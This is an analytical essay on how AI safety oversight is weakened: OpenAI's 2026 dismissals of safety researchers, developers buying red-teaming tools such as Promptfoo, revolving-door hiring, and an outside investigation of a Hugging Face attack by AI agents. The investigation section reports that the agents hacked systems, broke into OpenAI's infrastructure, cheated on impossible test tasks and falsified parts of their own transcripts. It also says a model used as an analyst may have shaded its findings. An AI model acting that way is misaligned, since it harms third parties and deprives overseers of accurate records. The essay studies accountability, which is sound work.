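In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team it had formed in 2024. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, relays a report that the company moved six or seven employees to other teams, without revealing which ones. OpenAI called it a routine reorganisation. That July, the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that it had placed safety in a structure reporting to a research lead.

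### Three dismissals in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

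The dismissals came after a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that a new OpenAI model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, says OpenAI then began an investigation, and its security staff asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyse the attack. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

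Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first. Wang was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information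 outside the company.

OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company calls this a "breach of trust" and says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to the NPR report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations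 the three made after their dismissal, which included working with outside evaluators and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes each researcher mishandled. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi doubts the company's account but acknowledges that it may have good legal or ethical reasons for withholding this information. The researchers have given more detail, but they also have reputations to defend. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees outside safety who did the same things. If it dismissed them too, its explanation would be much more convincing.

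The dismissals could discourage other safety staff whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, though nobody has independently measured this. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations. Researchers who investigate accidents with outsiders handle secrets every day, so under vague rules they could be dismissed for doing their work. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could show which rule someone had broken.

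The Journal's report also shows a difficulty with the merged reporting line. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might get too little access. Both concerns are reasonable, but Glaese was responsible for the research as well as its oversight.

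In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers with ties to its safety teams, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused them of leaking information. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

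On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigations.

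OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds, internal records could show whether safety staff objected to particular tests and who overruled them, which would be better evidence about capture than a general claim about culture.

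### What companies commit to in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Several criteria concern power over internal teams. Internal auditors, for example, check whether a company's controls work, and should be independent of the managers who run those controls. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Only three scored above 10% for having a board committee that oversees risk: OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver at 90%, and Anthropic at 25%.

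| Score for written commitments | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

OpenAI's board committee earned its score because it can demand information from managers and reverse their decisions. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to this committee. The Safety Advisory Group is weaker. It scored 90% as an advisory body but only 50% for its ability to challenge managers, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it.

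A company can also use advice it received in private to defend its decisions in public. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the model had not needed the disputed safeguards, and cited the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The group may well have been right, but outsiders cannot tell how hard it questioned the decision.

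Anthropic's policy, as Stelling and colleagues assessed it, relies more on a single executive. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, which gives the officer some control over the budget. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the policy promises a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. But the officer makes the final decisions together with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them, and one person will struggle to do both.

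An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy named three internal councils that might review safety decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". An employee with a concern, or a regulator looking into one, learns much less from that phrase.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than what it has written. xAI scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers, but Kim is suing the company. A company with few written commitments could have a safety team that nobody dares to overrule.

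### Has the company spread the work or ended it?

Unlike outsiders, insiders see a model months before its release, know which records exist, and hear about problems that colleagues would not put in a report for strangers. Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed someone like Korbak to help METR from within. Governments value inside experience too, which is one reason the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024.

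Closing a separate team can also be sensible. Google and Meta have also scattered safety staff in reorganisations, and Axios reports that the companies all defended this as a way to bring safety work into the whole business. The GPT-4o episode, in which relevant safety research went unused, supports their argument. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Which side is right may depend on the company.

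To find out which is right in a given case, one would have to follow the work after the team closes. If a company has spread the work, it should be able to name the people who now do each part and say how much of their time it takes. OpenAI has not even revealed which teams the Mission Alignment staff joined. Superalignment looks worse because its leaders left, and a company cannot spread the expertise of people who have resigned. But it can hire replacements, so the number of experienced safety staff a year later would be better evidence than the departures alone.

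Someone also has to see all the results together. A model might be moderately good at hacking and moderately good at acting unsupervised, and specialists in two separate teams might each decide that their part was acceptable. In the disputed Preparedness case, Constantin's original article argued that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI answered that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If that is right, and if Jain sees the results before a launch and can delay it, this looks more like spreading the work across teams than abolishing it.

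A company would find it harder to explain away figures on computing power and test dates. OpenAI could publish the share of its compute that went to safety work before and after each reorganisation, and how many planned tests its staff finished before each launch, without revealing how its models work. If safety's share kept falling and staff finished more of the tests after launch, the company would have cut safety work, even if it still employed everyone on the old team.

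## When the company buys the tool or hires the examiner

An outside checker is better protected from budget cuts and dismissals than an internal team, because it doesn't report to a manager at the company it examines. The company can remove that protection by buying the checker or hiring the people who run it.

### What a new owner decides

Suppose a model developer buys a 20-person firm that sells a tool for testing chatbots. Before the sale, the firm's customers used models from six developers, including the buyer, so the firm did best when it found faults in all six.

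The new owner decides what the engineers work on. It will probably ask them to test its best-selling products, which is a reasonable request and makes the tool better at that job. Tests for the other five developers' models slowly go out of date, though nobody decided to neglect them. The owner also decides who may use the tool and on what terms.

The purchase also changes when the firm publishes faults. It used to publish them on the day a new model came out. Now it first reports faults in the owner's model to the owner's engineers, who want time to fix them before publication. Security researchers often give companies such time. But a customer choosing between models that week will see the faults in five other models and not those in the owner's.

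Finally, the owner can close the tool. A large company would hardly notice the lost revenue.

A purchase can also improve a checker, because the 20 engineers may get more money and access to the model's inner workings that no outsider had. The outcome depends on how the owner uses its control once the tool produces an embarrassing result.

### CrowdTangle

In November 2016, Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a small company whose tool showed which public posts were spreading on social media. Publishers had used the tool mainly to follow their own posts and find stories. Facebook made it free and later opened it to academics and fact-checkers, so at first the purchase gave outsiders a better view of the platform.

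CrowdTangle became a check on Facebook, though nobody had designed it as one, when journalists and researchers used it to trace false stories and see which posts did well. In July 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, began posting a daily list of the ten American link posts with the most reactions, comments and shares. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often filled most of it. Facebook executives objected that these figures did not show how many people had seen a post. The objection was fair, because a post that excites a small audience can collect more comments than one that ten times as many people scroll past.

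Roose reported in July 2021 that Facebook had broken up the CrowdTangle team that April and moved its staff under the department that deals with harmful content. The team had worked fairly independently since the purchase. Brian Boland, a former vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle, told Roose that Facebook's top leaders did not want to give outsiders the data to hold the company accountable. Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's co-founder and chief executive, left later that year.

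In August 2021 Facebook published its own report on the most widely viewed posts. Days later the *Times* revealed that the company had held back an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was a news story about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook then released that edition, saying it had wanted to make some fixes first. The company had answered the complaint about engagement figures by counting views, but it now decided when the public saw the count.

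Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in early 2022. It closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, although more than 100 organisations had asked it to wait until January 2025. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms and that a replacement, the Meta Content Library, was better suited to new rules on giving researchers data.

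The Content Library includes view counts and comments, which CrowdTangle lacked. But only researchers at academic and non-profit institutions can apply, which shuts out most commercial newsrooms. Approved researchers have to do much of their analysis inside a controlled environment that limits what they can export. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared the two tools in July 2024 and found the Content Library less transparent and less accessible. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for giving researchers public data were too burdensome. Meta denied breaking the law.

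It is less clear that the purchase caused the loss. CrowdTangle depended on Facebook's data before Facebook owned it, and after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal of 2018, Facebook cut off data to many independent tools. An independent CrowdTangle might have shut down then. Facebook's ownership may even have kept it running for several more years, until it became embarrassing. The timing of the break-up and Boland's account suggest that embarrassment mattered. Meta also had real technical reasons for closing the old tool, but it could have kept the tool open through the election despite them.

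### Promptfoo

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications. The tool simulates a user or an attacker, records which attacks work and refines the next attempt. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, developers adopted it on the understanding that it belonged to no single vendor, and Promptfoo listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

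Promptfoo also tested OpenAI's models and published the results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, Promptfoo found the first critical fault within half an hour. It reported the same day that its techniques had raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to as much as 78.5%.

When it announced the purchase, OpenAI (2026) said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and continue the open-source project. It also pledged to keep the current licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from a range of providers.

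So far OpenAI seems to have kept the promises about the code. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found in November that Promptfoo still had the same licence and that its developers had released a new version on 25 October. In the spring, after Promptfoo had become part of OpenAI, its page still advertised comparisons between OpenAI's models and those of Anthropic and others. In June OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to users of its own testing product, Evals, which it was winding down, with closure scheduled for 30 November. Meta, by contrast, closed the tool it had bought and kept the one it had built.

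However, neither the company nor the founders promised to keep publishing attacks on OpenAI's models the day those models are released, and an open-source licence cannot make anyone do so. If Promptfoo promptly published tests of Anthropic's and Google's next models but stopped publishing tests of OpenAI's, its users would lose that information even if the code stayed free.

Promptfoo's users could switch to one of the nine other open-source tools that Agent Security Index lists, including Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Programmers could also copy Promptfoo's code and develop it separately, though they would need the time and skill to keep up with new attacks. CrowdTangle's users had no such alternative because only Meta had the data.

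### An offer that Goodfire declined

Some companies that check AI models refuse to be bought. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that analyses the computations inside AI models to explain their behaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, says the talks took place over the summer, while OpenAI was investigating security incidents involving its models. The price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

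Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. As thezvi points out, this is a commercial reason, and it may be more dependable than a principled one while it lasts. A supplier to competing developers could lose the others' business if one of them bought it. But the decision also depends on the price offered, and a firm running out of money will decide differently from one that investors value at over a billion dollars.

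The prospect of a sale can also influence a firm that is never sold. Founders who hope a particular developer will buy their firm have a reason not to embarrass that developer.

### How often buyers kill what they buy

The best evidence on buyers who shut down what they bought to protect themselves comes from the drug industry. A company with a profitable drug may gain little from finishing a similar one, since the new drug would mostly take sales from the old, but it may gain a lot by keeping the new one away from a competitor.

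Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested this idea in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of more than 16,000 drug projects begun between 1989 and 2010. Most experimental drugs fail, so a cancelled project proves nothing by itself. The economists therefore compared purchased projects that overlapped with a product the buyer already had, meaning that both targeted the same kind of illness and worked in the same way, with purchased projects that did not. Development continued after the purchase in about 13.4% of the overlapping cases and 17.5% of the others, a relative drop of 23%.

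They then estimated how many purchases were meant to kill a project. The estimate assumes that development always stopped after such a purchase, and that the other overlapping purchases went as well as those without an overlap. On those assumptions, about 23% of the overlapping purchases must have been killings to bring the average down from 17.5% to 13.4%. Just under a quarter of all purchases involved an overlap, so killings made up about 5.3% of the total. The figure rises to 7.4% with a more optimistic assumption about how the projects would otherwise have gone.

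The drop was larger when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent, as one would expect if it were protecting its profits. These deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must report them to the US competition authorities.

The percentages do not transfer to safety tools. A tool that finds faults in a model does not compete with the model for customers, as a rival drug would with the buyer's own drug, and the developer may want the tool for its own engineers. A drug company that buys a patent can also stop anyone else from making the drug, whereas OpenAI cannot recall the copies of Promptfoo that others already have. In these respects, a buyer looks less likely to kill a safety tool than a drug.

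The drug study also measured whether projects continued, which is unusually easy to observe. A testing tool can continue for years, with new features and happy users, while its owner avoids the tests that would embarrass it. A study of this kind would still count that tool as a survivor.

The same comparison could be made between testing tools bought by AI developers and those bought by companies that build no leading models of their own. Agent Security Index records some of the second kind: the security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. There are still far too few deals for averages to mean much, but anyone planning such a study could start recording now which tools publish bad results, and about whom.

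### Control without a purchase

A company can gain much of this control through contracts. Kazimirov describes three deals from 2024 in which Google, Microsoft and Amazon licensed the technology of the AI start-ups Character, Inflection and Adept and hired most or all of their staff. The start-ups remained separate companies but stopped building their own large language models. Kazimirov calls such deals quasi-mergers and argues that the buyers designed them to avoid scrutiny by competition authorities, but acknowledges that the start-ups may also have needed a new plan in a fast-changing market.

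Character, Inflection and Adept did not test other companies' systems, but a company could make the same kind of deal with a firm that does. The testing firm would keep its name, website and licence fee but lose everyone who knew how to run the tests.

Smaller contracts can also shift control. A developer might pay for exclusive use of a new test, or for the right to approve any report that mentions its models. American merger review looks mainly at purchases of shares and assets, so nobody in government need see such a clause. Competition officials who did see it would ask about prices and rivals before asking whether the public had lost a safety check. Goodfire declined to sell, but in November it agreed to work inside OpenAI as one of its embedded assessors.

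### Examiners who change sides

When a company hires an examiner, it gains similar control over them. It sets their tasks, and a confidentiality agreement limits what they can publish. Their old employer loses their knowledge. Unlike software, people can also anticipate the move, so oversight may suffer before anyone changes employer. An examiner who hopes to work for a company next year may go easy on it now.

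There is good evidence that this happens. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they covered, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the result.

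Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found something similar among US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners who later joined private firms had granted more patents to their future employers, and had also been lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The leniency towards other firms is, if anything, more worrying, because checking where each examiner ended up would not reveal all the affected decisions.

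By contrast, enforcement lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, were on average tougher if they later joined firms that defend clients against the agency. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. They judged toughness by outcomes such as how much money the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. They found some signs of leniency only in a group based in Washington.

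The difference is probably due to what each employer wanted from the hire. A company with an inflated rating can borrow more cheaply, so it benefits directly from a lenient analyst. A law firm sells its clients protection from tough prosecutors, and hiring a tough prosecutor is the best way to advertise that service.

A government examiner of AI models has reasons to be strict with developers and reasons to be lenient. Developers pay well for people who are good at breaking models, and an examiner shows that skill by finding faults. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and an examiner who wants to stay in the field will probably have to work for one of them or depend on its cooperation, which is closer to the rating analyst's position.

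### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government, at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

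He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself from all CAISI work related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the second recusal, a director of OpenAI's parent could help the government judge OpenAI's competitors. But it also prevents CAISI from using one of its most experienced evaluators for that work.

CAISI was poorly placed to absorb the loss. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that one director had resigned after three months, and that the Trump administration had removed the previous one after four days because of ties to Anthropic. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had also asked the centre's staff to report informally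 to a White House office.

Supporters of the appointment can point out that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Christiano also seems an unlikely person to hire for reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

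The less favourable reading is that AI companies are hiring the people who might otherwise restrain them. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) listed the appointment alongside several others, including Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July, and Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff whom Anthropic made a director. A month earlier, Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, had described such hiring as one of the industry's tools for winning lax rules and lucrative contracts. Most of these people made or advised on policy, though, and hiring a policy adviser for their contacts gives a company something different from hiring a tester.

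Some critics worried more about what Christiano would now feel able to say. In comments on the copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* posted to the forum LessWrong, one argued that he had in effect committed himself not to speak frankly about AI companies. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some experts to give up speaking out publicly in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions while others stayed independent. Christiano confirmed there that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had not discussed this publicly before. He also said he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and owned none at the time of the discussion.

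The critics base their case on a pattern of hiring and on what a director can say, but they do not point to a test in which he went easy on OpenAI. Checking for the kind of leniency found among rating analysts would require comparing his assessments of OpenAI's models with someone else's assessments of the same models. CAISI could make this comparison possible by releasing its old evaluations.

His new position has a conflict of interest that recusal at CAISI does not address. The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, so if its committee delays a release and the company loses money, the Foundation loses money too. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The committee could help by publishing its decisions to delay releases and its reasons for approving any that safety staff had objected to.

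## When the auditor sees only what the audited company provides

An auditor that no company has bought or hired still has to learn about the product from the people who built it. Those people can influence the auditor's verdict by choosing what to show, without offering anyone a job or threatening a budget.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose. Each group could refuse, but it knows less than the people making the proposal.

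In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project, or none, from several that look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects are bad enough that neither wants to choose blindly. The superior has probability *E* of learning how every project would turn out, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts his proposal. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

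Aghion and Tirole's reasoning about hierarchies also applies to an auditor with the right to approve or reject a product. Suppose the auditor has a 20% chance of finding out independently what it needs to know (*E* = 0.2), while the company has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9). The auditor then follows the company's view with probability (1 − *E*)*e* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and its own view 20% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, neither side knows enough. The auditor could overrule the company in all of these cases. If it doubled its own chance of finding out to 40%, the company's share would fall to 54%.

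An auditor who goes along with the company need not be lazy or corrupt. Suppose the best decision is worth 100 to the public, and the company's preferred decision is worth 50 on average. An auditor who acts only on their own findings achieves 20 on average. One who also accepts the company's view whenever they have none of their own adds 36, for an average of 56.

However, the model assumes that what the subordinate wants is, on average, also good for the superior. If the company's preferred decision would leave the public worse off by 50 on average, accepting it yields 20 − 36 = −16, and the auditor should reject anything it can't check. So the auditor needs to know how far the company's interests differ from the public's, and it may have to judge that from information the company supplied.

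An auditor that trusts a company also has less reason to investigate it. In this example, raising the auditor's chance of finding out by one percentage point is worth 0.55 if the company's preferred decision is worth 50, but only 0.19 if it is worth 90. But an auditor that investigates less will be slower to notice if its trust is misplaced.

The subordinate in the model can choose which of his findings to pass on, so he does not have to lie. He also has more real authority when the superior is rushed or overworked and has less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they only get involved once it is finished.

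### What the company can choose

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The company and the auditor first agree to review only, say, English conversations from May, which leaves out anything that went wrong in Spanish or in June.

Of the company's 10,000 medical conversations that month, 200 contained dangerous advice. To supply a sample, an engineer searches for words such as "overdose" and gives the auditor 500 conversations, 60 of them dangerous. The auditor reads all 500 and correctly reports 60 dangerous conversations. Nobody has lied to it, but it has missed the other 140 because they were not in the sample.

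The company may also supply the metric, for example by counting advice as dangerous only if it names a dose. It may require the auditor to search the records with the company's software, and decide which employees the auditor can interview. It may also remove confidential details from the report before publication.

There can be good reasons for all of this. Medical conversations are private, and engineers are busy. A metric written by the people who know the product may be better than anything an outsider could write in a week. But a choice made for a good reason can hide as much from an auditor as one made to deceive.

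A second source of information can help an auditor detect what is missing from the company's sample. If 100 users had complained to a consumer group about dangerous advice, the auditor could look for their conversations in the sample. Finding only 30 of them would be a strong sign that most of the dangerous conversations were missing. Outside researchers did something similar at OpenAI in August 2026.

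### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the two originally planned, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

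OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The researchers could therefore say very little about how careful the company had been.

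OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the ExploitGym test had itself contributed to the misbehaviour. A company has an obvious interest in an answer that puts some of the blame on a test, but the question was fair and the answer useful. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

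The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They first received about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, then asked for more and got about 200. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains, so the search might have missed agents that took part in less obvious ways.

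To find out how much was missing, the researchers used a second record, a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three, and OpenAI, searching more thoroughly, found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Both records came from OpenAI, but the researchers could detect the gaps in the transcripts because the message board didn't have the same gaps.

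OpenAI had already had a chance to provide more data. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader set, but said they would also be happy to proceed with the data they had if their report explained its limits. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting more would take substantial extra time. The researchers' next draft warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers already had some of these transcripts.

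This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and linked six more to an agent. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They also learned during this visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. An investigation that ended after the two planned days would have missed the falsification.

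The extra access is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable report. The company didn't have to invite anyone back, and it gave the researchers time with nine of its own researchers. But OpenAI made each of these decisions, so another company could follow the same procedure and stop at the first 80 transcripts.

The researchers could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The researchers relied on OpenAI's assurance for some other facts, such as that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed nothing that contradicted it.

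### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). The researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave them free use of it, worth about $400,000, and increased the speed at which they could run it tenfold over the three visits. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

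GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

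METR says it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled in its analysis. The researchers did not notice any lies, but were not confident that they would have. Checking by hand was difficult because the model had written well over a thousand pages of analysis.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overworked superior knows that a subordinate has his own interests. Here the researchers could not tell whether their analyst had any, and it was reading messages from agents much like itself. If it made the agents look better than they were, the error could have come from a habit of taking text at face value or from something worse, and the result would look the same either way.

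The alternatives also had drawbacks. People could not have read the material in the time available, so relying on them would have meant a far smaller analysis. A competitor's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its secrets through another company's system. Perhaps the best option would have been a model with public weights, running on OpenAI's own machines. Even if that model was less capable, the researchers could have given it a sample of the same transcripts and looked for where the two models disagreed.

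### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about the methods to protect intellectual property.

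These cuts appear to have done little damage. The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers can't check this claim, but the three researchers who made it are named and can be held to it.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a report which embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders after an accident. They acknowledge in a footnote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

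This is unusually direct evidence for part of the causal test for merger capture. The researchers needed something that only companies could give, and they say this need influenced what they wrote. They do not say which passages it influenced or whether the original wording was better, so their statement does not show that they served OpenAI at the public's expense. Their motive was also partly public, since people will learn less about future accidents if companies stop inviting investigators. But every evaluator that depends on an invitation can use the same argument to justify softening a sentence, most persuasively when the findings are worst.

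Few captured auditors would publish such a footnote. Because of it, readers know to allow for some tact in the wording, and critics can quote it against METR.

### From a September pledge to the November terms

By the autumn, AI companies were promising outsiders much more access. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to thezvi.

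Evaluators had been asking for this because they usually saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo welcomed the companies' pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

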